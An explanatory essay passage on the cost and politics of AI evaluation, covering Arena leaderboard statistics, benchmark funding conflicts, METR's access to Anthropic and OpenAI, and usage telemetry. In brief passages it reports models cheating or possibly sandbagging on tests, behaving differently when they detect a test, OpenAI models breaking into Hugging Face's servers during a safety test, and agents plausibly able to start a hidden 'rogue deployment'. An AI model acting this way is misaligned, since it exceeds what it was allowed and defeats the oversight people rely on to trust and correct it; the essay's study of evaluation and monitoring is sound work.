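But evaluators would not get all of that saving. Prices fall partly because newer, smaller models can match older, larger ones. This helps people who only want to use an ability, but anyone who wants to know how a particular model behaves still has to run that model, at whatever its developer charges. Epoch AI also cautions that the trend may look faster on benchmarks than it is in practice, since small models trained to imitate large ones tend to do unusually well on benchmarks and to be more brittle elsewhere.

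Timing is the bigger difficulty. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (Cottier, 2025) estimates that evaluating new capabilities thoroughly and promptly costs perhaps millions of dollars a year. The same capabilities soon become cheap, and many more people can use them. An evaluator who waits for the price to fall may learn about a danger only when it is already widespread. In the meantime, the developer's own results are often the best evidence available, and other people start to build on them.

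Still, a government or a large foundation could easily afford a few million dollars a year. The cost of evaluation gives developers a head start, but a determined funder could catch up. An outsider with more chips could test open-weight models, but would still need the developer's permission and money for fees to test a closed one. That permission is a separate obstacle, and a larger one before a model's release.

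### How Arena turns votes into a ranking

Most people rely on public leaderboards and never run an evaluation themselves. The best-known leaderboard began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and is now a company called Arena. In each comparison, called a battle, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite the rankings when they launch models, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026).

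Arena has begun to rank models on safety too. In October 2026 it added an Alignment Index, which its *Leaderboard Changelog* describes as a measure of failures such as unauthorised actions and deceptive claims to have finished a task. If developers compete on this index as they do on the main ranking, Arena's choice of which failures to measure could set a norm for how agents should behave.

Arena cannot simply count wins, because a model that meets weak opponents would look too good. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians also apply to sport. Each model i has a strength βᵢ, and the probability that it beats model j is

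P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(βⱼ − βᵢ)).

A computer finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. If A beats B in 60% of their battles, its odds of winning are 1.5 to 1. If B beats C equally often, the statistical model multiplies the odds and predicts that A will beat C at 2.25 to 1, or 69% of the time, even if A and C have never been compared directly. Arena then converts the strengths into ratings. On the usual scale, a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of 10 to 1, so a 100-point lead means winning 64% of battles, and a 10-point lead just over 51%.

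The method assumes that a chain of opponents connects all the models, that visitors keep asking similar things, and that the recorded results are a fair sample of what each model can do. Arena's practice of letting developers test models privately put the last assumption in doubt.

### Choosing the best of 27

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied 2 million battles involving 243 models from 42 providers. Arena's published records left out unreleased models, so the researchers also collected 5,864 battles from the site between January and March 2025. They asked the anonymous models who had made them, and voted only for ties to avoid affecting the ranking. In March alone, they found 27 private variants that identified themselves as Meta's and ten that identified themselves as Google's. These counts are approximate because models sometimes name the wrong maker.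 Meta released its Llama 4 models shortly afterwards. Providers could see the private scores and publish only the variant they preferred.

This raises a published score even if the variants are all equally good. Let each have the true rating R and a measured rating of R + σz, where σ is the standard error and z is a random draw from the normal distribution. The best of 27 stays below R + xσ only if every one of the 27 draws is below x. If Φ(x) is the chance that one draw is, the chance for all of them is Φ(x)²⁷:

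- x = 1: 0.8413²⁷ ≈ 0.01
- x = 2: 0.9772²⁷ ≈ 0.54
- x = 3: 0.99865²⁷ ≈ 0.96

So the winner's measured rating almost always exceeds its true rating by more than one standard error, and nearly half the time by more than two. The average excess, ∫ x d[Φ(x)²⁷], is 2.0 standard errors.

How much that matters depends on the number of votes. After 1,000 battles against evenly matched opponents, a model's win rate has a standard error of 0.5/√1000, or 1.6 percentage points. Near 50%, each percentage point is worth about 7 rating points, so σ is about 11 rating points. The average overstatement in rating points is as follows.

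| Equally good variants | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each | 10,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 | 5 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 | 7 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 | 8 |

These are modest amounts, but the top models' scores are often close together. When Singh and colleagues secretly entered the same model twice, the copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. That 17-point gap is barely larger than its standard error of about 15 points, so chance easily explains it. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. That gap is a little over twice its standard error and may reflect a real difference.

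Singh and colleagues' most disputed result comes from simulating a provider that tests many variants. They reported in one place that ten variants would add about 100 points, and in another that 20 would add about 50. The technical note *Feedback on Figure 7* objects that the answer depends entirely on how much the simulated variants were assumed to differ. In its published reply, Arena estimates the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The simple calculation above gives 14, so if the variants are equally good, Arena's estimate is much closer than the simulated ones.

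If the tested models are not equally good, choosing the one with the highest score also tends to find a better model, at least by the standard of Arena's visitors. Arena considers this a benefit because a benchmark should help developers find their best model. It also points out that the effect of luck shrinks as new votes arrive. A score that is 22 points too high after 1,000 private votes would be about 7 points too high once 2,000 new votes are averaged in.

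However, new votes do not remove the effect of tuning a model to please Arena's visitors. Meta entered a different version of Llama 4 Maverick from the one it released to the public. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena also changed its policies. The customised version may well have deserved its score, but readers who took that score as a measure of the public model were misled.

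Choosing the best-scoring variant of a model distorts results less on benchmarks where every variant answers the same questions, because related variants tend to make the same mistakes, so chance affects their scores in similar ways. Yang and Chen (2026) calculate in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* that scores from 27 related variants may need no more correction than scores from 5 to 19 independent ones. On Arena, different visitors test each variant with different prompts, so it is more reasonable to assume that chance affects each score independently.

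Many rankings are fragile even without private testing. Yang and Chen found that 391 of the 394 cases where one provider's model ranked directly above another's on the Open LLM Leaderboard lacked statistical support, even before they allowed for hidden variants. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) examines SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 programming tasks. Two of the benchmark's 173 entries tied for first at 79.2%. The researchers estimate that this score was 0.9 percentage points too high because the luckiest of many good models tends to come first. They could not confidently separate the top 13 entries. The record score rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points.

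Xu and colleagues derive a rule that halving the overstatement takes four times as many tasks, which makes an agent benchmark cost about four times as much to run. Compute does matter here, because whoever can pay for the larger test can show that a small lead is real.

### Who receives the prompts and votes

Arena's visitors supply realistic prompts and human judgements for free, and developers can learn from both. Singh and colleagues estimate that 61.4% of the data went to closed models, 29.7% to open-weight models, and 8.9% to fully open-source models, whose makers also release their training code or data. OpenAI received 20.4% and Google 19.2%. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together received 62.8%, 68 times the combined share of leading academic and non-profit laboratories such as the Allen Institute for AI and Stanford.

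Arena objected that the study put the share of open models at 8.8%, and said the real figure was 40.9%. Most of this disagreement is about definitions. The study counts open-weight and open-source models separately, and their combined share is 38.6%, close to Arena's figure. By either count, a few companies received most of the data.

Arena's own choices produced much of the inequality. On some days a single model from OpenAI or Google took part in 34% of all battles, while the highest share for any model from Reka, a small developer, was 3.3%. Arena says it shows the best models more often to improve visitors' experience. It had also stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, though it officially listed only 47 as retired. Access to data also depends on who hosts the model. A developer that runs its own API can collect every prompt sent to its model, but if another firm hosts the model, the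 developer may have to ask Arena for a 20% sample.

To find out how much Arena data helps a model, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model with 7 billion weights. They trained each copy for the same number of steps but varied the share of Arena data in the training mixture. They then had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge each copy's answers against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from Arena.

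| Arena data in the training mixture | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while general knowledge, as measured by MMLU, fell slightly. If the gain carried over to human votes, it would be worth about 200 rating points, ten times the benefit of choosing the luckiest of 27 variants. The experiment cannot show whether it would carry over. Arena points out that ArenaHard is a fixed test with no human votes, so its results are weak evidence about the live ranking. Singh and colleagues had already noted that model rankings on the two correlate at 98.6%, but that correlation comes from models that nobody trained for the test, and training for it might not raise both scores equally.

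Another possible explanation is that prompts from real conversations are better training material for a chatbot than the mixture they replaced. The drop in MMLU scores does not rule this out, because a model can get better at conversation without learning more facts. But some of the benefit is probably specific to Arena, because 7.3% of its prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word the following month.

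Compute played a limited part in this. It helps a developer make and run many variants, and each variant brings in more prompts. When Cohere entered three variants instead of one, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. But a rival with the same chips would not have received the votes already cast, and it would still have depended on how often Arena chose to show its models.

### Interests on both sides

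Eight of the paper's thirteen authors worked at Cohere, which develops models that compete on Arena, and the other five worked at universities or the Allen Institute. The project started after Cohere staff noticed that Arena was showing one of their open-weight models less often than closed ones. The authors disclosed this. The connection is more reason to doubt the paper's judgements, such as whether the disparities amounted to favouritism, than its central counts, which readers can check against a published list of the private models.

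Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories and concluded that only some providers knew they could enter several models. Arena replied that it had published its rules in March 2024, that any provider could submit as many variants as capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere itself since the start of 2025. Even if Arena is right, a rule that sets no fixed limit on entries mostly helps companies with many variants to enter. That part of the advantage depends on compute and on staff to tune each variant, and it would exist even if nobody at Arena intended it.

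Arena now has its own commercial interest. The Next Web reports that it began selling evaluations in September 2025 and that by June 2026 its revenue was running at $100 million a year. Roof and Drew report in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round* that its customers include OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft, and that some of the money it raised would pay for compute to run the models it evaluates. Neither account gives evidence that customers can buy a higher rank. But Arena would lose income if a large customer left, which gives that customer some influence over Arena's rules, however many chips the customer uses.

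Arena has changed its rules since the dispute. In July 2025 it began to give less weight to battles between models that appear often, so that frequent appearances no longer distort the scores. In September it added a "preliminary" label for any model that a developer had tested anonymously before release. The label stays until enough new votes have come in. Arena had originally promised the label only where a provider tested more than ten models at once, but it had also promised to keep it until 2,000 new votes had come in, and the current policy gives no number. Arena now publishes a list of the models it has retired. In May 2026 it corrected for two more biases that it had found in votes from a new type of battle. One of them favoured models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of a conversation.

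Singh and colleagues mainly recommended that Arena publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit how many variants a provider could test, perhaps to three at a time. Arena adopted neither recommendation. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw a model before it has a public score. Developers also receive the conversations. Only 20% of battles are guaranteed to exclude unreleased models. A developer that releases a model early on Arena must confirm in writing that the public version will be identical, which addresses the problem that Llama 4 exposed.

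The April 2026 version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, said that new and leading models might appear more often. The current version omits this but still allows adjustments for "overall user experience". Reweighting protects the scores from such adjustments but doesn't make the distribution of prompts more even.

### Benchmarks that developers pay for

Developers can influence a test more directly by creating it. OpenAI built both PaperBench and MLE-Bench, so it decided which research abilities they measure and how. Because many groups could not afford the full PaperBench, OpenAI also made a cheaper version that costs about $4,200 and checks an agent's code without running it. Groups with less money can use this version, but it is a weaker test, and OpenAI chose its limits.

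FrontierMath is a more troubling case because the benchmark came from an independent organisation. Epoch AI, the research group that also tracks chip ownership, created it with money from OpenAI. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 of the questions and owns them. OpenAI has the questions and solutions for all but 50, which Epoch AI held back to check results on problems OpenAI had not seen.

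Many people learned of the arrangement only after the benchmark had become well known. In the online discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, one commenter called it "an incredibly obvious conflict of interest" and was surprised that the contract had prevented Epoch AI from disclosing it earlier. Owning the answers does not prove that OpenAI trained on them. But a company can gain from seeing a test early without training on the answers, for instance by learning which kinds of problem to practise. The 50 held-back questions would not reveal this preparation if they resembled the rest.

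Epoch AI had approached several possible funders before it agreed terms with OpenAI, because good questions require expert mathematicians, who are expensive. OpenAI's advantage came from its money and its contract, so a rival with the same chips would still have lacked the 250 solutions. A foundation without any chips could have paid for the questions and kept them from every developer.

Epoch AI has since tried a different arrangement for a set of unsolved problems. On its *FrontierMath* page, it offers paid access to the programs that check answers and promises every buyer the same access, with no exclusive deals. The fees pay for more problems. Well-funded developers are still the most likely buyers.

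## Outside evaluators and the access they depend on

Outside evaluators, however well funded, can learn only as much about a closed model as its developer allows. The developer chooses which version to share, for how long, and what else to reveal. Two events in late 2026 showed how much evaluators depend on those choices. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, published an assessment of Anthropic based on eleven weeks of work there. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom linked the dismissal to his communication with METR.

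### What each kind of access can show

| Access | What the evaluator can do | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Show that the released product gives a harmful answer | How it responds to prompts nobody tried |
| Unreleased model | Find a problem before the public gets the model | Whether the released version will differ |
| Model without safeguards | Tell inability apart from refusal | How well the safeguards work |
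| Weights | Retrain the model and examine its internal activity | How the developer trained it and uses it |
| Internal documents and staff | Compare the developer's claims with its own data | Whether the developer has shown everything relevant |

One harmful answer proves that a model can give harmful answers, but a clean record proves much less. Suppose a model fails a certain kind of test with probability p. The chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible:

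(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

After 300 tests without a failure, an evaluator can rule out failure rates above about 1%. A service that handles a million such requests a day could still fail on 10,000 of them.

The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use. Tests before release could therefore miss dangerous abilities.

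Safeguards can also hide what a model is able to do. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, so an evaluator who gets a refusal can't tell whether the model could have answered. Evaluators can find out by testing a version without the refusals. They need to know because users may later find a way around the safeguards.

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a developer can let evaluators read it. METR had this access when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an automated review of the reasoning helped METR judge that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and also caught many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist gave METR more confidence that the test results weren't misleading.

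Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than black-box access, which shows them only a model's inputs and outputs. With the weights, auditors can calculate which changes to a prompt are most likely to produce a harmful answer, instead of guessing. They can also retrain the model briefly to see whether a suppressed ability returns. Documents about the model's training and the company's own tests help them decide where to look. Casper and colleagues conclude that auditors should always disclose what access they had, because a black-box test examines a model much less thoroughly than a test with fuller access.

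*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be a required minimum because it works for any kind of model, reveals little about how the model is built, and carries fewer risks than deeper access. The two papers are compatible, since a minimum need not be sufficient. But the second also claims that repeated queries are guaranteed to reflect how a system behaves in practice, and the findings of Bengio and colleagues make that hard to accept for current models.

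Evaluators need several kinds of access at once to answer some questions. In early 2026 METR tested the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and also received non-public information about how the companies used them. METR concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge. Testing the models could show what the agents were able to do, but METR needed the companies' information to know what opportunities the agents had.

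### Testing on the developer's terms

Evaluators often get far less than this. In July 2026 some testers told Axios that they had much less time with new models before release than they used to, in some cases days instead of weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). Researchers often shared a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly reached its usage limit.

Such limits weaken the conclusions an evaluator can draw. If a quota allows 30 runs of a long task, finding no failures rules out only failure rates above roughly 10%, and the evaluator has no time to follow up anything odd.

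Shared limits may reflect security rules, a rushed release or neglect. A shortage of chips is unlikely to be the main reason, since a large developer could multiply the testers' quota for a small fraction of what it already spends on compute. Axios doesn't report how many testers face these conditions or at which companies, so it is unclear how common they are.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, gave Axios a more basic explanation for the short testing windows and limited access. Companies let evaluators see private models voluntarily, and "as a result, you have to stay on their good side". Even if a developer makes no threats, an evaluator who expects to need access again next year has a reason to soften a criticism or avoid asking for too much. Outsiders would struggle to detect this because they would never see the stronger criticism.

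More time before release would not solve everything. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, argues that a capable model with harmful aims could do damage during training or internal testing. During a safety test a week before Axios published its article, OpenAI's models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. To catch such behaviour early, evaluators need access to models that a company may never release, which public interfaces do not provide.

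### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR got unusually deep access at Anthropic to study how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the work. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

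*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes measures of training, the compute used for each kind of training, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither asked for nor received access to use the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's records of how they performed.

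METR estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Part of the evidence was an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025:

acceleration = growth per year after October 2025 / growth per year before it ≈ 1.9.

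At that rate, one year brings nearly two years of progress at the earlier pace. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covered only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable assumptions, for example about how task difficulty is distributed, gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic also had a rather slow period before late 2025, which could make the later rise look larger.

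The published numbers therefore show that progress probably sped up, but by how much is very uncertain. A single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model, with no lasting change in pace, could explain the scores of the public models. Internal data included the scores of newer, unreleased models, which made a lasting change more plausible.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace doubled overall, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old pace if its effect adds to the other causes, or 1.7 times if it multiplies them. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Compute may still matter, because the AI systems that help Anthropic's researchers need chips to run on.

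Staff impressions would have been a poor substitute for this analysis. In informal polls, Anthropic employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. A researcher who writes an experiment in an hour may still wait days for the result.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessment discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. This included intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could say that a redaction mattered to a conclusion, but could not show readers the redacted information.

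Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and called the details commercially sensitive. A measurement of which methods speed up research would help a rival, so anyone worried about a race between developers has grounds to keep it private. The same redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and a reader cannot tell how much each concern influenced a particular cut.

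Redaction on this scale is not inevitable. METR (2025) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage risk and found the redactions justified on balance. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed four companies, found that none of the redactions were important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. The later subject was more sensitive because evidence about what speeds up AI research also shows how to speed it up.

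Anthropic had planned to let METR check how it divided its compute between improving capabilities and safety work. Bot Mutiny reports that the company dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. Knowing this split makes it easier to judge a developer's claim to take safety seriously, and outsiders can't work the split out from the size of the developer's data centres.

### METR's criticism of the risk report

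The access also let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with what it had written privately. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97.

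The public wording was accurate if the true figure was 1.97. But a reader would reasonably have assumed a figure well below two, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

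METR had earlier criticised Anthropic's February 2026 report, writing that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey had a small sample and poorly chosen questions (METR, 2026). These reviews are evidence that an evaluator will sometimes embarrass a company it depends on for access. They can't show how much criticism an evaluator with guaranteed access would have published. METR noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

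The voluntary system also penalises openness. METR could find the gap between the public and private wording only because Anthropic shared the private version. A developer that refuses such a review avoids this criticism, even if its public statements are less accurate.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators learn a lot from conversations with staff, so they also depend on what employees feel free to tell them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company described a "breach of trust" and said that an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). It denied that the dismissals had to do with "safety concerns or speaking out", but did not specify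 the information or actions involved.

The researchers gave a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in public posts. Balesni had worked with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI systems. According to the letter, he carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. All three feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement, and they urged the company to keep its promise to let in outside safety monitors.

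OpenAI brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said the company gave him no further details.

Both accounts could be true. Korbak may have broken a rule about confidential information while doing what he understood to be his work. Without seeing the messages and the rule, outsiders can't judge whether the rule was reasonable or whether OpenAI applied it fairly. The public record also doesn't show that OpenAI wanted to keep METR from learning anything in particular.

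Two weeks later METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, published the results of a three-week exercise inside OpenAI that found weaknesses in the company's system for monitoring its internal agents. So OpenAI had not prevented all critical findings from being published. But the exercise concerned the system as it stood on or before 21 July, so it is weak evidence of how freely staff spoke to evaluators after the dismissals. Employees elsewhere in the company may have become more cautious whichever account is right. Agreeing in advance what staff may tell an evaluator would reduce that risk.

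### Making access less dependent on goodwill

Anthropic has moved partway towards such an agreement. In October it began giving a METR team what it calls employee-like access, which it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices, on company laptops and with many of its internal tools. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that Anthropic cannot veto publication. It can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. On paper this is much narrower than Anthropic's right in the November assessment to remove any non-public information. Its effect in practice will depend on whether Anthropic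 interprets the categories narrowly when a finding is awkward.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that the comparison fails because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. The last point is the most serious. A bank can't remove its examiners, because their authority comes from law. METR can publish criticism that may hurt a company's reputation, but it can't force the company to hand over a document or change a decision.

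A legal right of access would fill that gap and, unlike a voluntary agreement, would also apply to developers that refuse to cooperate. The EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models in some circumstances, appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access through an interface or other technical means, including source code. In the United States, Mowshowitz endorses a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks Congress should ask for METR's full assessment. A subpoena could obtain existing evidence, but regular testing needs a standing right of access and an agency with staff able to use it.

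Safe harbours protect researchers who test public products without an invitation. Their work involves trying to break safeguards, which a developer's terms of service may forbid, and the developer can close their accounts. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues, in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, asked companies to promise not to sue or suspend researchers for good-faith safety research. Developers worry that attackers would pose as researchers. Conditions such as registering beforehand and reporting flaws privately first would make that harder, though the company should not be the only judge of who qualifies. A safe harbour does not provide access to unreleased models or internal records.

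Money from other sources removes one kind of dependence. METR announced on its updates page in August 2026 that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. That is many times the few million dollars a year that Cottier estimated it would cost to test new capabilities promptly. METR's main remaining weakness is its need for access, which money alone doesn't secure.

Personal ties are harder to remove than financial ones. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. One member of the November team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Companies and evaluators recruit from the same small pool of people who understand frontier training. Disclosure and waiting periods between jobs would help, but would make it somewhat harder for evaluators to hire.

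### Security and trade secrets

Every outsider with access to a model or its records gives thieves another possible way to steal them. In March 2026 attackers stole a key METR used to access public models and ran up a large bill, and in May others probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes that neither group obtained sensitive information, and it has since spent more on security (METR, 2026). A similar attack on an evaluator that held a copy of a frontier model's weights could do lasting harm, because the developer can't recall a stolen copy.

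Evaluators seldom need to take a copy of the weights, however. They can run tests on the developer's machines, either through an interface that offers deeper functions without letting anyone copy the model, or in a secured room. Casper and colleagues propose technical, physical and legal safeguards of this kind. METR (2026) also limits what its own staff know. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and only the researchers directly involved learn about an unreleased model, which they discuss by codename. These measures answer much of the security objection to deeper testing, but the developer still controls the machines and often the logs.

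Trade secrets are harder to handle because the evaluator has to publish something. METR has suggested giving different audiences different amounts of detail. PulseAugur's machine-written summary of METR's 2025 proposal lists government bodies, outside researchers and trusted intermediaries as possible recipients of information too sensitive for the public. A second evaluator could then check the first one's reasoning against the full evidence without revealing that evidence to competitors. That would have been useful in November, when the public had to rely on METR's account of what the redacted evidence implied.

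METR acknowledges that competitive information might still leak, and that developers who must share what they find may avoid looking for risks. Requiring developers to disclose existing results would make this avoidance more likely, while giving evaluators the right to run new tests would make it less likely, because evaluators could look for those risks themselves.

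## Who sees how models are used and what goes wrong

Tests can show what a model can do, but only records of its use, known as telemetry, show what people ask it for and how it responds. These records mostly stay with the company that runs the model. Outsiders see what that company chooses to publish, unless a law requires it to disclose more or someone finds traces of the model's activity elsewhere.

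### What developers record

Much of a chatbot's telemetry consists of conversations, which include users' prompts, the model's answers, and details such as the time and the account. Automatic filters or employees add safety flags to conversations that may break the rules. When the model works as an agent, the developer can also log its actions, such as the pages it opened and the commands it ran, and often the reasoning it wrote out first. Incident reports take more work, because someone has to notice a problem and work out what happened. Developers also have records of their own use of AI in research and testing, which often involves newer models than customers can get.

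Counts of safety flags are easy to misread. Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are dangerous. Its filter catches 95 of them but also flags 0.1% of the harmless conversations, or about 10,000. Fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. A company that publishes only its total number of flags therefore reveals very little about how people misuse its model.

### One request, three routes

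Suppose an insurance company employee asks an AI agent to find flood statistics on a government website and summarise them. If the insurer uses the AI developer's own service, the developer can store the prompt and the summary, check the prompt for misuse and log each page the agent opens. The contract determines how long the developer keeps this data, and some business customers arrange for it to store nothing.

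The insurer could instead buy the same model through a cloud company such as Amazon, which runs the model in its own data centres. Amazon tells customers of this service, called Bedrock, that the models' developers cannot see their prompts. The developer may then learn little more than how much customers use its model, and it relies on Amazon to spot misuse.

If the insurer runs an open-weight model on its own chips, it decides what to record, and nobody else sees the prompts. If it rents the chips, the cloud company can see its usage and traffic but would not normally read the prompts.

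| Record | Developer's own service | Cloud reseller | Self-hosted open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and answer | Developer and customer | Cloud company and customer; developer only if the contract allows it | Customer |
| Safety flags | Developer | Usually the cloud company | Customer, if it installs a filter |
| Agent's reasoning and actions | Developer, and the customer for tools it runs itself | Cloud company, and the customer for tools it runs itself | Customer |
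| Requests that reach the website | Website's operator | Website's operator | Website's operator |

The website's operator sees requests for pages by every route, but not who asked for the statistics or why.

When a model is sold through a reseller, whoever controls the machines it runs on has access to the telemetry. A developer's advantage depends more on its customers than on its chips. A rival that received the same chips would have none of the developer's existing logs, and would collect few of its own until people started using its model.

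### How private logs become public knowledge

A company that wants to publish findings from its users' conversations has to summarise them without exposing anyone. Alex Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic described one method in *Clio* (2024). Claude, Anthropic's model, reads each conversation and writes a short description that leaves out identifying details. A program groups similar descriptions, and Claude gives each group a title and a summary. Clio then drops groups that are too small, checks the rest for private information and arranges them into broader topics. In a test on about 20,000 artificial conversations, it recovered the known mix of topics with 94% accuracy.

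The minimum group size protects privacy but can hide rare events. If a group needed at least 100 accounts to appear, a fraud involving 20 would not show up as its own group. Anthropic's safety staff can look more closely than readers of the published summaries can. They used Clio to find a network of accounts producing search engine spam, although no single conversation in it broke the rules.

The choice of categories also affects the results. Anthropic's first large study of Claude and the economy, in early 2025, sorted conversations using a US government list of the tasks in each occupation, and put 37% under computing and mathematics. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues from OpenAI and academia, classed only 4.2% of messages as computer programming. Claude attracts more programmers, which probably explains much of the gap, but the studies also counted different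 things. A list of occupational tasks is useful for studying jobs but much less so for finding out how many people turn to a chatbot because they are lonely.

Chatterji and colleagues classified 1.9% of messages as being about relationships and personal reflection. Users were sending 18 billion messages a week, so that share came to about 340 million. The same finding can look trivial if a company reports the percentage and alarming if it reports the number. The study covered only consumer accounts, so it left out use by businesses.

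Companies also publish some cases of misuse. Claims Journal's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026) summarises an OpenAI report on accounts whose owners posed as a dating agency, law firms and US officials. Such reports help other companies recognise the same schemes, but they are a poor guide to how common misuse is, because developers choose which cases to publish and cannot count the ones they missed. Bengio and colleagues found that harms such as AI-assisted fraud and blackmail were well documented, but systematic data on their frequency and severity remained limited.

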